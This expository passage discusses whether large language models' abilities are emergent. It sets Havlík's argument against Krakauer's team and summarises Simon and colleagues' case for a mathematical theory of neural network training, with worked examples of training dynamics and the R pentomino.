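Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the abilities of large language models are genuinely emergent. His argument starts from nonlinearity. If one layer only doubled its input and the next only tripled it, a single layer that multiplied by six could replace both. Nonlinear functions between the layers prevent this, so each parameter's effect depends on many others. Tiny changes to the starting parameters can then alter the outcome of training, much as tiny disturbances alter the weather. The ability to recognise a cat belongs to the whole network rather than to any single neuron, and Havlík argues that nobody can deduce it from what the neurons do.

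He also objects to defining emergence by comparing large and small models. If developers had only ever trained large models, nobody would know that small ones lacked an ability, but the ability and its causes would be the same.

Much of his disagreement with Krakauer's team is about the word. Havlík grants that a trained network with fixed parameters gives the same output for the same input. He and Krakauer's team both reject definitions based on sudden scores, and both want researchers to look inside the network. But their tests for emergence can give opposite results:

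| Network | Does the whole have an ability that nobody can deduce from the parts? | Is there a simpler description that still predicts? |
|---|---|---|
| One that adds by rotation | No, researchers worked out the method | Yes |
| One with thousands of unrelated heuristics | Perhaps | No |

There is also a factual disagreement. Havlík writes that a detailed description of a network's neurons is not enough, even in principle, to deduce satisfactorily how the network generalises. This is wrong for the network that learned modular addition, though it might be true of much larger ones. Sensitivity to small changes doesn't prove his claim, because someone who knows the exact starting values can still simulate a chaotic process. Krakauer's team cites researchers at Anthropic who could describe a language model's mechanisms faithfully only with an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Research, rather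 than a different definition of emergence, is needed to find out whether simpler descriptions of such models exist.

### The case for a theory of training

Simon and colleagues expect to find simple descriptions of the training process, even if the finished network is complicated. They see complexity as the main obstacle because researchers can record every parameter, gradient and internal value. They give five kinds of evidence that theorists can overcome this complexity.

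The first is that mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. Consider a network that multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another, both starting at the same small value. Only their product *u* affects the output, and training should bring it to the correct value *s*. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, *u* changes at the rate 2*u*(*s* − *u*), which gives

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

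where u₀ is the starting product and *t* is the number of steps times the learning rate. If u₀ = 0.001 and *s* = 2, the product has reached 3 per cent of its target at *t* = 1 and 99 per cent at *t* = 3. If a network has to learn three such products, with targets of 2, 1 and 0.5, it gets halfway to them at *t* = 1.9, 3.5 and 6.2. The formula gives the time of each jump before training starts, and it explains why the strongest pattern in the data comes first.

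Theorists can also simplify networks by imagining them infinitely wide, as physicists derive the gas law by imagining infinitely many particles. Using this method, theorists found two kinds of training, which depend on how the network's output is scaled. With a larger scaling, the parameters hardly move and the network behaves like a linear model, while with a smaller scaling it develops new internal features.

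Simple laws sometimes describe real networks too. Besides the scaling law for loss, Simon and colleagues cite a rule about the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes. When training uses all the data at every step, the greatest curvature tends to rise until it is near 2 divided by the learning rate, and then stays there. A parabola illustrates part of the reason. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the parameter's distance from the minimum by −0.9, so the parameter settles. At 21 the factor is −1.1, and the parameter swings further away with each step.

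A fourth kind of evidence is that theorists have worked out how to adjust training settings for a network's width, so developers can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. Finally, very different systems sometimes behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Simon and colleagues also reply to sceptics who say that decades of work have produced no theory. They answer that large networks worth measuring are recent. They concede that a theory of whole language models is far off, but partial theories already help developers choose settings. Some critics want a theory of data instead, but Simon's team thinks both are necessary. Others expect AI to explain itself before people do. The team answers that human experts will probably remain involved, and that people who oversee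 AI will need a theory they can understand.

The evidence is good for a theory of how training proceeds but weaker for a theory of particular abilities, because most of it concerns averages such as the loss. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to be too low-level to deal with meaning on its own, and they look to research on circuits to connect it with what models do.

### Determined, but not yet explained

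The three senses of "account for" differ most clearly in the case of the R pentomino. Its five living cells and a one-sentence rule determine that it will settle after 1,103 steps, but nobody can predict this from the cells and the rule without running the game. Even watching all 1,103 steps doesn't explain why the number isn't 900.

A complete recipe, together with the seed and the hardware's behaviour, determines a model's abilities, but it can't be used to predict an ability that can be derived only by carrying out the training. A full record of the training would not explain the ability either. Bedau warns that step-by-step derivations contain so much accidental detail that they can hide a simpler explanation covering many cases. Two runs with different seeds can produce the same ability through different sequences of parameter values, and a good explanation has to cover both.

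Researchers can also predict a result without explaining it, as with the scaling law for loss, or explain one they could not have predicted, as Nanda's team did with a sudden improvement. With an explanation, they also know what would have happened under other conditions. For example, Baherwani's team traced slow learning to misdirected attention and removed most of the delay by correcting the attention.

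A trained model is therefore more than its ingredients only in the sense that a list of them doesn't describe what they produce together. Neither the code for the modular-addition network nor the table of sums contains an instruction to rotate anything, but with a random seed they were enough to produce a network that adds by rotation.
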